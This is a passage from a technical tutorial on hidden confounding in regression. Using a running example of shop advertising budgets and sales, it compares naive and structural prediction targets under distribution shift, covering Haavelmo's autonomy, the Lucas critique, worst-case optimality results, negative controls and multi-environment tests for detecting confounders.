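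The planner can't apply this rule using budgets alone, because a top-up of 2 for every shop and a rise of 2 in average demand change the distribution of X in exactly the same way. The naive line has an MSE of 7 in both environments, but the structural line has an MSE of 5 after the top-up and 21 after the rise in demand. The best predictor is 2X − 2 after the top-up and 2X + 2 after the rise in demand. Zuo and Wang show more generally that a shift in a hidden cause and a shift in a variable that carries information about it can have the same effect on the distribution of the covariates, even though a different model predicts better in each case.

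With some sales figures from the new shops, the planner could settle this case and correct the level of either line. The errors would then return to 3 and 5, as in the original shops. But correcting the level does not fix the naive line when the link is reversed, because its slope is then also wrong for prediction.

Even a record of the naive line's errors can mislead the planner. If demand stops affecting sales, so that d = 0, the naive line's MSE is (0 − 1)² + 2 = 3, the same as in the original environment. The planner would see no deterioration, even though sales have become much easier to predict and the structural line now has an MSE of 1.

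### Prediction error and the effect of a change in X

The structural line's large errors in the rows with 17 and 21 don't count against it as a guide to policy. In every environment in the table, Y equals X plus something that doesn't depend on how X is set. If head office adds a thousand euros to a shop's advertising budget, sales rise by a thousand euros, whether average demand is 0 or 2 and whether the confounder effect is 2 or 4. The errors come from demand that the line leaves out, and that demand is the same with or without the extra advertising.

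Conversely, good forecasts after a policy change do not show that the naive slope measures the policy's effect. Suppose the finance director raises every budget by a thousand euros, so that c = 1. The naive line's MSE is then 4, still lower than the structural line's 5. But the naive line predicts that average sales will rise by two thousand euros, when they actually rise by one thousand. It predicts individual shops' sales better only because it still captures differences in demand between them, and this gain in accuracy outweighs its error about the average.

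*From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) reports the same gap in simulated retail data where prices respond to hidden demand. More data generally improved the forecasts, but it improved predictions of a price change's effect only when the model had instruments.

This argument holds only if f stays fixed. If advertising works less well abroad, perhaps because fewer people there see the posters, the structural slope from home will also be wrong there, because removing the confounding protects an estimate only against changes in confounding.

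### When a straight line is safer than a flexible model

An analyst who expects the bias to change might consider a simpler model, on the grounds that it fits fewer peculiarities of the home market. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when this reasoning is right. They assume that the outcome Y has a stable linear part and that a hidden factor has the same effect on Y in every environment. Under these assumptions, the hidden factor makes the regression unstable only if its relation to X changes between environments. If its effect on Y can change too, as in the model of Schur and colleagues, that is another source of instability.

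Lin and colleagues then split the regression function in each environment into two parts:

E_e[Y | X] = ℓ(X) + g_e(X)

The linear part ℓ is the same in all environments. The remainder g_e may differ between environments, and it contains no linear component. They also assume that X has the same distribution in training and deployment. A flexible model with unlimited training data learns ℓ + g_0, where g_0 is the remainder in the training environment. A linear model learns only ℓ. In the new environment the linear model omits g_e, while the flexible model has g_0 in place of g_e, so the difference in MSE, flexible minus linear, is

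E[(g_e(X) − g_0(X))²] − E[g_e(X)²] = E[g_0(X)²] − 2E[g_0(X) g_e(X)]

The linear model therefore has the lower error if

A = E[g_0(X) g_e(X)]/E[g_0(X)²] < 1/2

A measures how much of the curvature learned in training remains in the new environment. In the simplest case, the new curvature is A times the old one. The flexible model then overshoots by a fraction 1 − A of the old curvature and the linear model misses a fraction A, so their errors are equal at the threshold, A = 1/2. The algebra is the same as for the naive and structural lines, with the unstable curvature replacing the bias.

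The chain can serve as an illustration. Suppose that at home demand is either busy or quiet, so the regression curve is x + 2 tanh(x), and that a neural network has learned it. At home the network has an MSE of about 2.80, against 3 for the best straight line, 2x. Abroad, demand varies smoothly and follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The regression function there is exactly 2x, so none of the curvature carries over and A is 0. The network's MSE rises to about 3.24, and the line's stays at 3. (Budgets have a slightly different distribution in the two countries, which departs from the assumptions, but the line is the best possible predictor abroad in any case.)

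With finite data, flexible models usually also have larger estimation errors. Lin and colleagues show that the threshold for A then becomes

1/2 + (V_F − V_L)/(2E[g_0(X)²])

where V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. In the illustration E[g_0(X)²] is about 0.20. If the network's estimation error exceeds the line's by 0.10, the threshold rises to about 0.75, and the line is safer even when more than half of the curvature carries over. The formula requires that, on average over training samples, the estimation errors do not line up with the curvature in the new environment. Lin and colleagues call this a strong simplifying assumption.

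The condition is sound but narrow, and an analyst can't check it without outcomes from the new environment. If the curvature is stable, a straight line only loses accuracy. A flexible model with suitable regularisation may also learn a nearly straight line when the data support one. Lin and colleagues mention a review of clinical prediction studies in which machine-learning methods did not consistently outperform logistic regression. They take it as evidence that such comparisons must be fair and carefully designed, not as proof that linear models are always better.

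The main limitation for hidden confounding is the assumption that the linear part is stable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can learn an unstable linear relationship. The naive line in the table does this, because its bias is entirely linear. If a lottery set the foreign shops' budgets, with the same normal distribution, the network's MSE would be about 7.08 and the naive line's would be 7. Replacing the network with the naive line would reduce the MSE by about 0.08, and using the structural line instead would reduce it by another 2.

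## When the structural function is the better target

The structural line predicts better than the naive line when a lottery sets the budgets, and worse when demand rises or its effect grows. Whether to estimate f therefore depends on which changes the planner expects. Economists have argued since the 1940s that structural relations are more stable than the regularities we observe, and statisticians have turned part of that argument into theorems that apply only to some kinds of change.

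### The argument from stability

The argument has four premises:

1. Separate mechanisms produce X and Y. In the chain, managers set budgets by the rule X = H + V, and customers respond according to Y = X + 2H + E.
2. One mechanism can change without the other. Head office can take budgeting away from the managers, and customers will react to a poster as they did before.
3. The changes to come will affect how X arises and will leave alone how Y responds to X and H.
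4. The structural function belongs to the customers' mechanism alone, whereas E[Y | X] depends on both mechanisms.

If all four hold, f carries over to the new environment and E[Y | X] may not.

Premise 4 follows from the omitted-variable formula, because the extra demand associated with an extra unit of budget depends on the managers' rule. The other premises are claims about the world. Premise 2 is plausible for posters, but less so if customers can find out how head office sets its budgets and adjust their behavior. Premise 3 is a forecast that is reasonable if the planner expects a new budgeting policy at home, but doubtful if the chain is moving into a country with different customers.

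The premises also leave open whether f predicts well, since a line can describe correctly what advertising does and still forecast badly.

### Haavelmo on autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, called this kind of stability autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, writes that many regard Haavelmo's 1944 work as the founding document of modern econometrics but have interpreted it in widely different ways.

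Haavelmo explains autonomy with the example of a car. Someone who tests the car on a flat, dry road can measure its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The curve may be very accurate and useful for driving, but it holds only as long as every part of the car stays the same, so it has little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism and still holds when the other parts change.

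Haavelmo makes this more exact by imagining all the structures an economy could have. The more of these structures a relation holds in, the more autonomy it has. He calls a relation confluent if it results from combining two or more others. A confluent relation usually has less autonomy than the relations it combines, and never more. The naive line 2X is confluent because it combines the customers' response with the managers' rule.

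His example from economic policy shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. When firms borrow more than people save, banks create the extra credit, and prices rise in proportion to it. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so it slows the rise in prices. Now suppose that for some years the banks follow a rule of their own, and raise the rate whenever credit is expanding. Combining the two relations gives

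change in prices = (k/c) × change in the interest rate

where k and c are positive constants, k for how strongly prices react to credit and c for how strongly the banks do. An analyst with data from those years would find that prices and interest rates rise together. Anyone who took this for the effect of interest rates would get the sign wrong. The banks respond to credit much as the managers respond to demand, and the relation lasts only as long as their rule does.

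Haavelmo also explains why such relations attract analysts. In any one period some important causes hardly vary, so a simple equation without them fits well, often better than theory would suggest. Analysts therefore leave those causes out, and the equation no longer holds when one of them changes.

A relation with little autonomy can still persist for a long time if the changes that would break it don't occur. A long record of stable fits is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, which also concerns changes that might occur but haven't. Haavelmo offers no formal test to use instead, and writes that finding autonomous relations "is an art". The equations alone don't show which one reflects the banks' rule, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how banks behave.

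Two decades later he applied the idea directly to regression. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, records his comment that the link between past and future under a new economic regime may be a parameter β rather than the expected value of y for given x. Another participant replied that he could not see what βx was supposed to give if not that expected value. The participant was thinking of the average of y when somebody observes x, whereas βx is the average of y when somebody sets x.

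### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. He agreed that these models forecast well over short periods, but argued that simulations with them could provide no useful information about the effects of a different policy.

One of his examples contains a hidden confounder. People base their spending on permanent income, roughly the income they expect to have on average over the long run. Their income in a given year is permanent income plus a temporary part, such as a bonus. An economist who observes only yearly income and spending, and regresses spending on income, finds the slope

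k × Var(permanent income)/(Var(permanent income) + Var(temporary income))

where k is the share of permanent income that people spend. If k is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.45. A permanent rise of 100 euros in yearly income would increase spending by 90 euros, twice what the regression predicts. A single bonus of 100 euros would increase it only slightly. If the government handed out random supplements and fines that doubled the variance of temporary income, the slope would fall to 0.30, although people would follow exactly the same rule as before.

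Regressions that also include income from earlier years eventually give the right answer for a constant supplement. Lucas shows that their error never disappears if the supplement keeps growing.

The effect of a policy can depend heavily on what people expect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' equipment purchases, assuming firms would regard the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that firms know to be temporary, with an average of one year on and five years off. This effect was about 4.5 times as large as that of a permanent credit, because firms have a reason to invest before the credit ends. He thought more realistic delays in investment would reduce the figure somewhat.

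His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed relation between high inflation and high output or employment. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what has happened to prices in general. If it rises more than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to demand for their product and produce more. The result is

output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

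with s positive. While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is a constant, and the data show a stable relation between inflation and output. A government that tried to exploit it by raising average inflation permanently would raise expected inflation by the same amount, and output would return to normal. The slope s can change too. If the general price level becomes more erratic, sellers attribute less of any price rise to their own product, and s falls.

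These examples support looking for something more stable than a regression, but they also raise a problem for f. Lucas says explicitly that his argument rests on the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it, not on errors in estimating the earlier structure. Suppose customers of the chain learn that a burst of advertising usually comes just before a sale, and begin to wait. Then f itself has changed, so premise 2 fails, and even a perfect experiment at home last year would give the wrong answer.

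Lucas's remedy is to model how people's behaviour depends on the rule the government follows, and to compare rules that people know and understand. This strategy seeks stability in more basic relations. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed it is open to Lucas's own critique. Haavelmo had anticipated the difficulty when he called autonomy a highly relative concept, since a still more basic system may lie behind any set of relations. An analyst only needs a function that will hold under the particular changes expected.

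### When f is worst-case optimal

Christiansen and colleagues study prediction in new environments that result from interventions on X, either directly or through an outside variable that acts on X. The functions in their model can have any shape, but the equations for Y and H and the distributions of the noise in them stay fixed. Premise 3 is now an assumption, and all the results below depend on it. A prediction rule is worst-case optimal, or minimax, if its largest MSE over a stated set of environments is as small as possible.

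Take any prediction rule g. Its error is the gap between f and g plus the disturbance, so its MSE in environment e is

E_e[(Y − g(X))²] = E_e[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[U²] + 2E_e[U(f(X) − g(X))]

E[U²] has no label e because interventions on X do not affect U. It is the MSE of f itself, which is 5 in the running example. The squared gap between f and g adds to the MSE when g differs from f. The product term can be negative, in which case the confounding lowers the MSE of g. For the naive line in the home environment, the squared gap is 2 and the product term is −4, so the MSE is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3.

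Suppose that at least one environment in the set makes X independent of H, as a lottery does, even if all the others preserve the confounding. In that environment, U is unrelated to X and averages zero, so the product term vanishes and no rule can have an MSE below E[U²]. Since f has an MSE of exactly E[U²] in every environment, no rule can have a smaller worst-case MSE than f. This is Proposition 3.1, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues trace its linear version to the invariance that Haavelmo described.

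The proof is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the environment without confounding. Suppose head office might fix every budget at the average. The naive and structural lines would then make the same prediction for every shop, and both would have an MSE of 5. At home, the naive line has an MSE of 3 and the structural line has an MSE of 5. Both lines are therefore worst-case optimal, and the naive line is never worse than the structural line. If a lottery instead gives budgets a small variance of 0.1, the naive line's MSE there is 5.1. The structural line is then better by the worst-case criterion, although few planners would accept an MSE of 5 instead of 3 at home to avoid 5.1 under the lottery.

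A planner may also care less about the largest error than about the largest avoidable error, where avoidable error is the amount by which a predictor's MSE exceeds the lowest possible MSE in the same environment. That minimum is 3 in the home environment and 5 under a lottery with variance 2. The structural line exceeds the minimum by 2 at home, and the naive line exceeds it by 2 under the lottery. A line with slope 1.5 exceeds it by only 0.5 in each environment. Proposition 3.1 does not establish that f is optimal by this standard.

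### Large shifts and wrong guesses

Proposition 3.2 requires no lottery, but it applies only to straight lines. If the interventions can make X vary without limit, the structural line is the only worst-case optimal line. Departing from it adds error in proportion to the average of X², whereas using the confounding can reduce error by an amount that grows at most with the square root of that average. With several covariates, the variation must grow without limit in every direction. Otherwise a line could differ from f in a direction where the covariates hardly vary, which would add little error.

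Head office could produce such variation by raising or lowering all budgets by ever larger amounts, even if managers went on responding to demand. In practice there is a limit. If every budget may move up or down by at most K, the worst-case optimal slope in the running example is

1 + 2/(2 + K²)

with a worst-case MSE of 5 − 4/(2 + K²). For K = 0 this is the naive slope of 2. For K = 2 it is 4/3, and the worst-case MSE is about 4.33, compared with 5 for the structural line and 7 for the naive one. The slope reaches 1 only as K goes to infinity.

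So a planner who knows the limit can improve on f. By Proposition 3.4, a rule tuned to one set of interventions does at least as well as f in the worst case if the real interventions all belong to that set, but it may do worse if some fall outside it. The line with slope 4/3 has an MSE of (35 + c²)/9 when budgets shift by c. This is lower than the structural line's MSE slightly beyond the planned limit of 2, but higher once c exceeds √10, about 3.16. The MSE is 7.9 for a shift of 6 and grows without bound as the shift increases. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that departing from f makes sense for analysts with reason to believe that the real changes will not go far beyond the ones they planned for.

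There is also a limit to how much a better rule can differ from f. By Proposition 3.3, if a rule's worst-case MSE is no higher than f's, the average squared gap between the two is at most four times the variance of U in every environment in the set. In the running example this bound is 20, which is loose, since the gap between the naive and structural lines is only 2 in the training environment.

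### When the data cannot identify a safe rule

All these results compare rules for an analyst who knows the whole system. Proposition 4.2 concerns an analyst who knows only the joint distribution of the training data. In a simplified version of the example behind it, demand H has standard deviation σ, and budgets and sales at home follow

X = H/σ + V

Y = X + H/σ + E

Because H/σ always has variance 1, the home records look the same whatever σ is. Now suppose the head office abroad sets every budget equal to H. Budgets there then have standard deviation σ, which cannot be estimated from the home records. A line with slope 2 has an MSE of (1 − σ)² + 1 there, which is 1 if σ is 1 and 82 if σ is 10. For any slope other than the structural one, a large enough σ makes the MSE arbitrarily large.

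The structural line has an MSE of 2 for every σ, while the best line for a known σ would have an MSE of 1. So f is safe here but not optimal, and no rule based on the home data is close to optimal for every σ. This holds even if another measured variable lets the analyst determine f exactly. Christiansen and colleagues rule the problem out by requiring that either all the interventions keep H's influence on X in its original form, as a fixed top-up does, or at least one of them removes it.

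New values of X are a separate problem, because the home data may determine f only over the old range of budgets. Christiansen and colleagues prove that knowing f is continuous does not limit the error outside that range, because two continuous functions can agree on every old budget and differ by any amount beyond them. A limit on the slope of f does limit the error. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit, and every new budget lies within δ of an old one. If all the interventions remove the confounding, a function that matches f over the old range and obeys the same slope limit has a worst-case MSE at most 4δ²L² above the minimum. With L = 2 and δ = 0.5, this bound is 4, nearly as much as the structural line's whole MSE in the running example.

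### The worst case depends on what varies

The running example can test the argument both inside and outside the theorems' assumptions. Let managers respond to demand with strength a and let demand affect sales with strength d:

X = aH + V

Y = X + dH + E

A line with slope b then has the MSE

(d − (b − 1)a)² + (b − 1)² + 1

Suppose first that d stays at 2 and that a may be either +1 or −1. The structural slope has an MSE of 5 in both environments. Any slope above 1 has a higher MSE when a = −1, and any slope below 1 has a higher MSE when a = +1, so the structural slope is worst-case optimal. Proposition 3.1 does not apply directly because both environments are confounded. But X and U are uncorrelated in an equal mixture of the two, so the proposition's reasoning still works for straight lines.

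Whether the structural function is the better target depends on how much the link can change. If managers abroad might respond to demand only half as strongly, so that a lies between 1/2 and 1, the slope with the lowest worst-case MSE is 1.8, which gives 4.2. The naive slope is almost as good, with a worst-case MSE of 4.25, while the structural slope has an MSE of 5 for every a in that range. A planner who is confident that the link will not disappear has little reason to prefer f for prediction.

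If a stays at 1 while the confounder effect d ranges from 2 to 4, the equation for Y changes, which violates the theorems' assumption. The slope with the lowest worst-case MSE is then 3, with an MSE of 9. The worst-case MSE is 11 for the naive slope and 17 for the structural slope. The naive line lies between f and the best line, so moving from the naive slope towards the structural slope increases the worst-case error.

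If the confounder effect d might instead fall to anywhere between 0 and 2, the naive slope is worst-case optimal, with an MSE of at most 3. The structural line is the best predictor at d = 0, but prediction is easy there, and the worst-case criterion gives priority to environments where prediction is hard. If the link between demand and the budget disappears, demand still affects sales but the budget no longer gives any information about it, so prediction becomes harder and f is the better target. Choosing a target therefore requires knowing whether the confounder's effect on sales or its link to the budget might disappear.

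### Shifts in the hidden confounder

Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated shifts in H to compare the structural coefficient with ordinary least squares, least squares adjusted for a measured outside variable, and anchor regression, a compromise method explained in a later section. They assumed that the analyst knew the structural coefficient exactly, say from earlier experiments. It still had a higher MSE than all the other methods at every shift they showed. Anchor regression was best for medium and large shifts, though both versions of least squares were slightly better than it for small ones.

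The running example behaves in the same way: the structural line does worse than the naive line wherever average demand moves. A line with slope 3 does something more surprising. Its error is

Y − 3X = −2V + E

which does not contain H. The MSE is 5 however much average demand moves, and even if demand becomes more variable. If average demand may shift without limit, 3 is the only worst-case optimal slope.

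The structural line's error, 2H + E, stays the same however head office sets the budgets, and this line is just as stable under a different kind of change. But a finance director who relied on the slope of 3 would expect extra advertising to bring in three times the sales it really does.

### Stability does not establish causation

The same issue arises when the quantity of interest cannot be observed, such as what a person wants. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses it for AI systems meant to learn human values from human behaviour. Such a system is given data on people's choices and has to infer the preferences behind them, and its model can predict the choices well but still get the preferences wrong.

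His example is a model of which drinks people buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperature. If some recorded variable correlates with warm weather, the model may treat it as a sign of a taste for cold drinks. The model may also attribute the variation to uncertainty about people's tastes, or underestimate how strongly they prefer one drink to another. More data of the same kind would not correct these errors.

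Steinhardt proposes a stricter test, under which analysts should trust a parameter value if it gives good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including hypothetical ones, and not just where they fitted the model. For causal questions, these should include the situation where somebody makes the relevant intervention. He admits that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since we usually do not observe the hypothetical situations.

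He also mentions that some people define a causal relationship as a robust statistical correlation. A commenter on the post replied that this definition is wrong. Siblings' eye colours have a quite stable correlation, but neither causes the other. Both depend on the parents' genes.

The objection refutes the definition but is weaker against Steinhardt's test, because intervening on one sibling's eyes would not change the other's, and a model that predicted otherwise would fail. But an analyst who only has data from naturally occurring environments cannot apply the part of the test that involves interventions. In the chain, records from many regions that differed only in average demand would favour the slope of 3, and its steady MSE of 5 would seem to confirm it. A change in how budgets are set would expose the problem. Under a lottery, for example, the MSE for that slope would rise to 13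 if budgets kept a variance of 2.

### Matching the target to the question

The table gives the target for each question and expected change. For the forecasting questions, "best" means worst-case optimal among straight lines.

| Question | Expected change | Target | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will Y be, given X? | None | E[Y \| X] | Slope 2, MSE 3 |
| What will Y be, given X? | Confounder link may reverse | Structural function | Slope 1, worst MSE 5 |
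| What will Y be, given X? | Managers' response to demand may fall by up to half | A line close to the naive fit | Slope 1.8, worst MSE 4.2 |
| What will Y be, given X? | All budgets may move up or down by at most 2 | A line between the naive and structural fits | Slope 4/3, worst MSE 4.33 |
| What will Y be, given X? | Average demand may move without limit | A line whose error does not depend on demand | Slope 3, worst MSE 5 |
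| What will Y be, given X? | Confounder effect may rise from 2 to as much as 4 | The best line for the strongest effect | Slope 3, worst MSE 9 |
| What will Y be, given X? | Confounder effect may fall from 2 to as little as 0 | Naive fit | Slope 2, worst MSE 3 |
| How would Y change if X were changed? | Any of the above | Structural function | 1,000 euros of sales per 1,000 euros of advertising |
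| How would Y change if X were changed? | Customers respond differently to advertising | The new structural function | Old data are not enough without a model of how the response changes |

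## Checking a regression for hidden confounding

The choice between the naive line and its alternatives matters only if there is a hidden confounder. We know there is one in the running example because we wrote the equations. Head office has only its records of budgets and sales, but it can still look for evidence of confounding, starting with checks that need no new data.

### A random hold-out sample

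Holding back a random part of the shop-weeks can reveal overfitting but not confounding, because the held-back shop-weeks come from the same environment as the rest. In the running example, the naive line has an MSE of about 3 on both the fitted and the held-back shop-weeks. Cross-validation repeats the split many times, which only estimates this same error more precisely.

A random hold-out sample can reveal overfitting or a badly chosen functional form, but a gap between the training and hold-out errors is not a sign of confounding. A neural network fitted to 50 shop-weeks could show a large gap even if every budget had been set at random, because it would have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

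### Holding out whole environments

If the records cover several regions, the analyst can leave out one region, fit on the others, and measure the error in the region left out. A high error there is weak evidence of confounding by itself, because other differences between regions can also raise it. For example, if the variance of the weather term E is 5 there instead of 1, the naive line's MSE rises from 3 to 7 even though the confounding is unchanged.

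A better measure is this error minus the error of a line fitted within the region, with both measured on the same held-out cases. If f is the same everywhere, this gap is the average squared difference between the two regions' biases, apart from sampling noise. The gap is 11 − 3 = 8 in a region where the confounder link is reversed. It is 3 − 1 = 2 where demand has no effect on sales, even though the naive line's error is still 3.

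The analyst can also subtract one region's fitted function from another's. If f is the same in both regions, it cancels, leaving the difference in bias, which Schur and colleagues call the contrast. For example, if a unit of demand adds 2 to sales in one region and 1 in another, the two functions are 2x and 1.5x, and the whole contrast of x/2 comes from the confounder.

A curved f can produce different slopes in different regions without any confounding. Suppose advertising has diminishing returns, with f(x) = x − 0.1x², and a lottery sets the budgets. If budgets are normally distributed around an average of μ, the best straight line has slope 1 − 0.2μ. The slope is then 1 in a region where the average budget is 0, and 0.4 where it is 3. Comparing average sales at the same budgets, instead of slopes, avoids mistaking this curvature for confounding.

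Those averages may still differ because advertising works less well in one region, or because sales there are higher for reasons unrelated to budgets. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments*, note that comparing effects across environments detects confounding only if the true effect is the same in all of them, which is not the case in many real settings. They also simulated data with no confounding and tested whether the outcome still depended on the environment at a given value of the treatment. This test gave more false alarms as the baseline level of the outcome varied more between environments.

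Equal slopes do not rule out confounding either. If managers and customers behave the same way in every region, every slope is 2, and half of that is bias. The slopes can also be equal because differences between regions cancel. In a region where the variance of demand is 1/4 and each unit of demand adds 5 to sales, the bias is 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as in the original shops.

The most useful environment to add is one where a lottery sets the budgets. With 100 such shop-weeks and a budget variance of 2, a typical 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.69 to 1.31, which excludes the naive slope of 2. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) develops a formal test that compares a randomised trial with an observational dataset. A trial can also falsely indicate confounding if advertising works differently in the shops that take part.

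### Negative controls

An analyst with no lottery and only one region can check for confounding by running a regression where no causal effect is possible. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes two kinds of variable for this check. A negative control outcome is a variable that X cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect Y. Either should share the suspected confounder with X and Y. If the regression still shows an association, something other than causation must have produced it.

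Their main example is a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. The researchers suspected that people who look after their health are more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to be hospitalised. After the researchers adjusted for the measured confounders, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of hospitalisation for flu after the flu season, when there was little virus to protect against. They also had a 17% lower risk of hospitalisation for injuries, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent. The researchers concluded that they had not fully controlled for confounding.

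In the chain, a negative control outcome might be an index of passenger numbers at the nearest railway station. The shop's advertising is unlikely to change how many people take the train, but a busy week in town does. Suppose the index equals H plus independent noise. Regressing it on the advertising budget then gives a slope of 1/2, although the true effect is zero. The slope shows that budgets are related to demand, but not how large the bias in the sales regression is. That bias is 1, because a unit of demand adds 2 to sales and only 1 to the index.

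The station control would falsely indicate confounding if managers rented more poster space whenever the station was busy, but its passengers never visited the shop. Station traffic would then affect budgets without affecting sales, so it would not be a confounder. The control would also miss any demand unrelated to train travel, such as extra demand on payday at a local factory.

The vouchers that head office hands out by lottery can serve as a negative control exposure. Shi and colleagues point out that a valid instrument meets the conditions for one. Once we know a shop's total budget, its voucher has no further effect on sales, yet the earlier regression of Y on X and A gave the voucher a coefficient of −1. With no hidden demand, the coefficient would have been zero. But if vouchers came with a compulsory price cut, they would affect sales directly, and a nonzero coefficient would not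 be evidence of confounding. (The gap between the naive slope and an instrumental estimate is a related check, as is the stability of an anchor regression when its tuning parameter changes. Later sections explain both methods.)

Finding a variable that cannot affect the outcome takes some ingenuity. Shi and colleagues list studies that compared a mother's smoking in pregnancy with the father's, and studies that used future air pollution as a control because it cannot affect present health. A control from the future works only if the outcome does not influence later exposure. Next week's advertising budget would be a poor control, for example, because a manager may spend more after a good week.

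The results can strengthen or weaken a causal claim. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) describes one case of each. A study of acute stress found more deaths from heart disease but no increase in deaths from cancer, which supported a causal effect on the heart. Another study found slightly more diarrhoea at higher concentrations of the bacterium *E. coli*, but respiratory symptoms rose by a similar amount. Confounding therefore probably explains at least part of the link with diarrhoea.

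Neither kind of result is conclusive. According to *Negative controls*, an apparent effect on a control can come from measurement error or missing data, and two biases can cancel to produce a null result. Shi and colleagues add that a rare control outcome may require a very large sample. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends listing the common causes of X and Y before choosing a control, and stating in advance which way the bias should point, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

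### Tests that use several environments

Comparing slopes across regions requires f to be the same everywhere. Karlsson and Krijthe's 2022 test instead assumes independent causal mechanisms. In the chain, this means that the distribution of demand, the managers' budgeting rule and the customers' response may all differ between regions, but knowing one of them gives no information about the others.

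Take two shops in the same region. If there is no hidden confounder, the second shop's budget should not help to predict the first shop's sales once we know the first shop's own budget. (If there are measured confounders, the test adjusts for their values in both shops.) Now suppose average demand varies between regions, following a normal distribution with variance 1. The best prediction of the first shop's sales is then

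2.25 × own budget + 0.25 × other shop's budget

The other shop's budget helps because it is a clue to demand in the region.

The test can detect confounding only if the managers' rule or the distribution of demand differs between regions. If only the confounder effect differs, budgets have the same distribution everywhere, so another shop's budget gives no information about the region. Comparing slopes would reveal the confounding in that case. If only average demand differs, the test can detect the confounding, but comparing slopes would not reveal it because every region has a slope of 2.

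A false alarm occurs if the mechanisms are not independent. Suppose head office gives larger budgets to regions with wealthier customers but distributes the money within each region by lottery. Another shop's budget then indicates local wealth and so helps to predict sales, even though the slope within each region is unbiased. Karlsson and Krijthe found that almost any dependence between mechanisms can produce such false alarms but cannot hide a confounder. They therefore suggest treating a positive result as evidence of either hidden confounding or dependent mechanisms, and a negative result as evidence against hidden confounding.

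Their interpretation of a negative result holds only if the test has enough power. Each environment contributes one pair of cases to a run, so the sample size in a single run is the number of environments, and a chain with six regions would learn little from one run. Combining results from runs on different pairs helped considerably in their experiments, but they saw no significant benefit beyond 50 runs.

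Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) propose a two-stage version in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*. The analyst first fits a model for the treatment and a model for the outcome in each environment. The analyst then tests whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across environments, by comparing their covariances with those obtained after randomly shuffling the estimates. In the chain, the treatment model is the region's average budget. If average demand in a region is m, the average budget there is also m and the sales line is 2x + m, so regions with higher average budgets have higher lines.

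The table shows the results of this test and the slope comparison for versions of the running example. Budgets in the fifth row are normally distributed with variance 2.

| What differs between regions | Hidden confounding within regions? | Line fitted in each region | Do slopes differ? | Does the line vary with the average budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 2x | No | No |
| Average demand m | Yes | 2x + m | No | Yes |
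| Top-up c to every budget | Yes | 2x − c | No | Yes |
| Confounder effect d | Yes | (1 + d/2)x | Yes | No |
| Average budget μ, with f(x) = x − 0.1x² | No | (1 − 0.2μ)x + 0.1μ² − 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wealth w, which raises sales by w and the average budget by w | No | x + w | No | Yes |

Neither check gives the right answer in every row. Effects can also cancel across regions. If average demand m and the top-up c vary independently with the same normal distribution, the average budget is m + c and the intercept is m − c. These two quantities are independent, so the test would not detect the confounding.

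In the 2025 paper's simulations, the test raised too many false alarms when the true relationships were quadratic and the analyst fitted straight lines. With quadratic or more flexible models, the false alarm rate fell below the intended 5%, but the test became less likely to detect real confounding as flexibility increased. Adding environments generally improved detection faster than adding cases within each one. The paper describes the method as "not a silver bullet" because a positive result is evidence against the assumptions as a whole and doesn't identify which one failed.

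Other researchers look for mechanisms that change in the same environments. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) assumes that each mechanism changes independently and in fewer than half of the comparisons between environments. If the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X keep changing together, a hidden variable probably explains both changes. That variable may be a confounder, or it may determine which cases are recorded. For example, if head office keeps records only for shops with sales above some level, and that level differs between regions, this selection changes both distributions.

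Their method distinguishes selection from hidden confounding by checking whether variables further upstream in the causal diagram also change. Selection based on sales changes the observed distribution of everything that causes sales, whereas a hidden confounder changes only the variables it affects directly. The method therefore needs a causal diagram and several measured variables. With only budgets and sales, it would attribute the effects of hidden demand to selection, because no measured upstream variable stays unchanged.

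*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) proposes ways to measure confounding on a scale from 0 to 1, as well as detect it. One measure compares each variable's distribution when the other is observed at some value with its distribution when somebody sets the other to that value. If all variables are normally distributed, the measure is 1 − √(3/5), or about 0.23, in the running example, and it would be 0 without confounding. But calculating it requires data from environments in which somebody has set the variables. An analyst with such data could estimate the effect of advertising directly, which would be more useful to the finance director than a measure of confounding.

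*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes a test that needs only one environment. An earlier section showed that the normal, linear version of the running example has the same distribution of X and Y as a system with no confounding, so any single-environment test must rely on some feature that this version lacks.

### Sensitivity analysis

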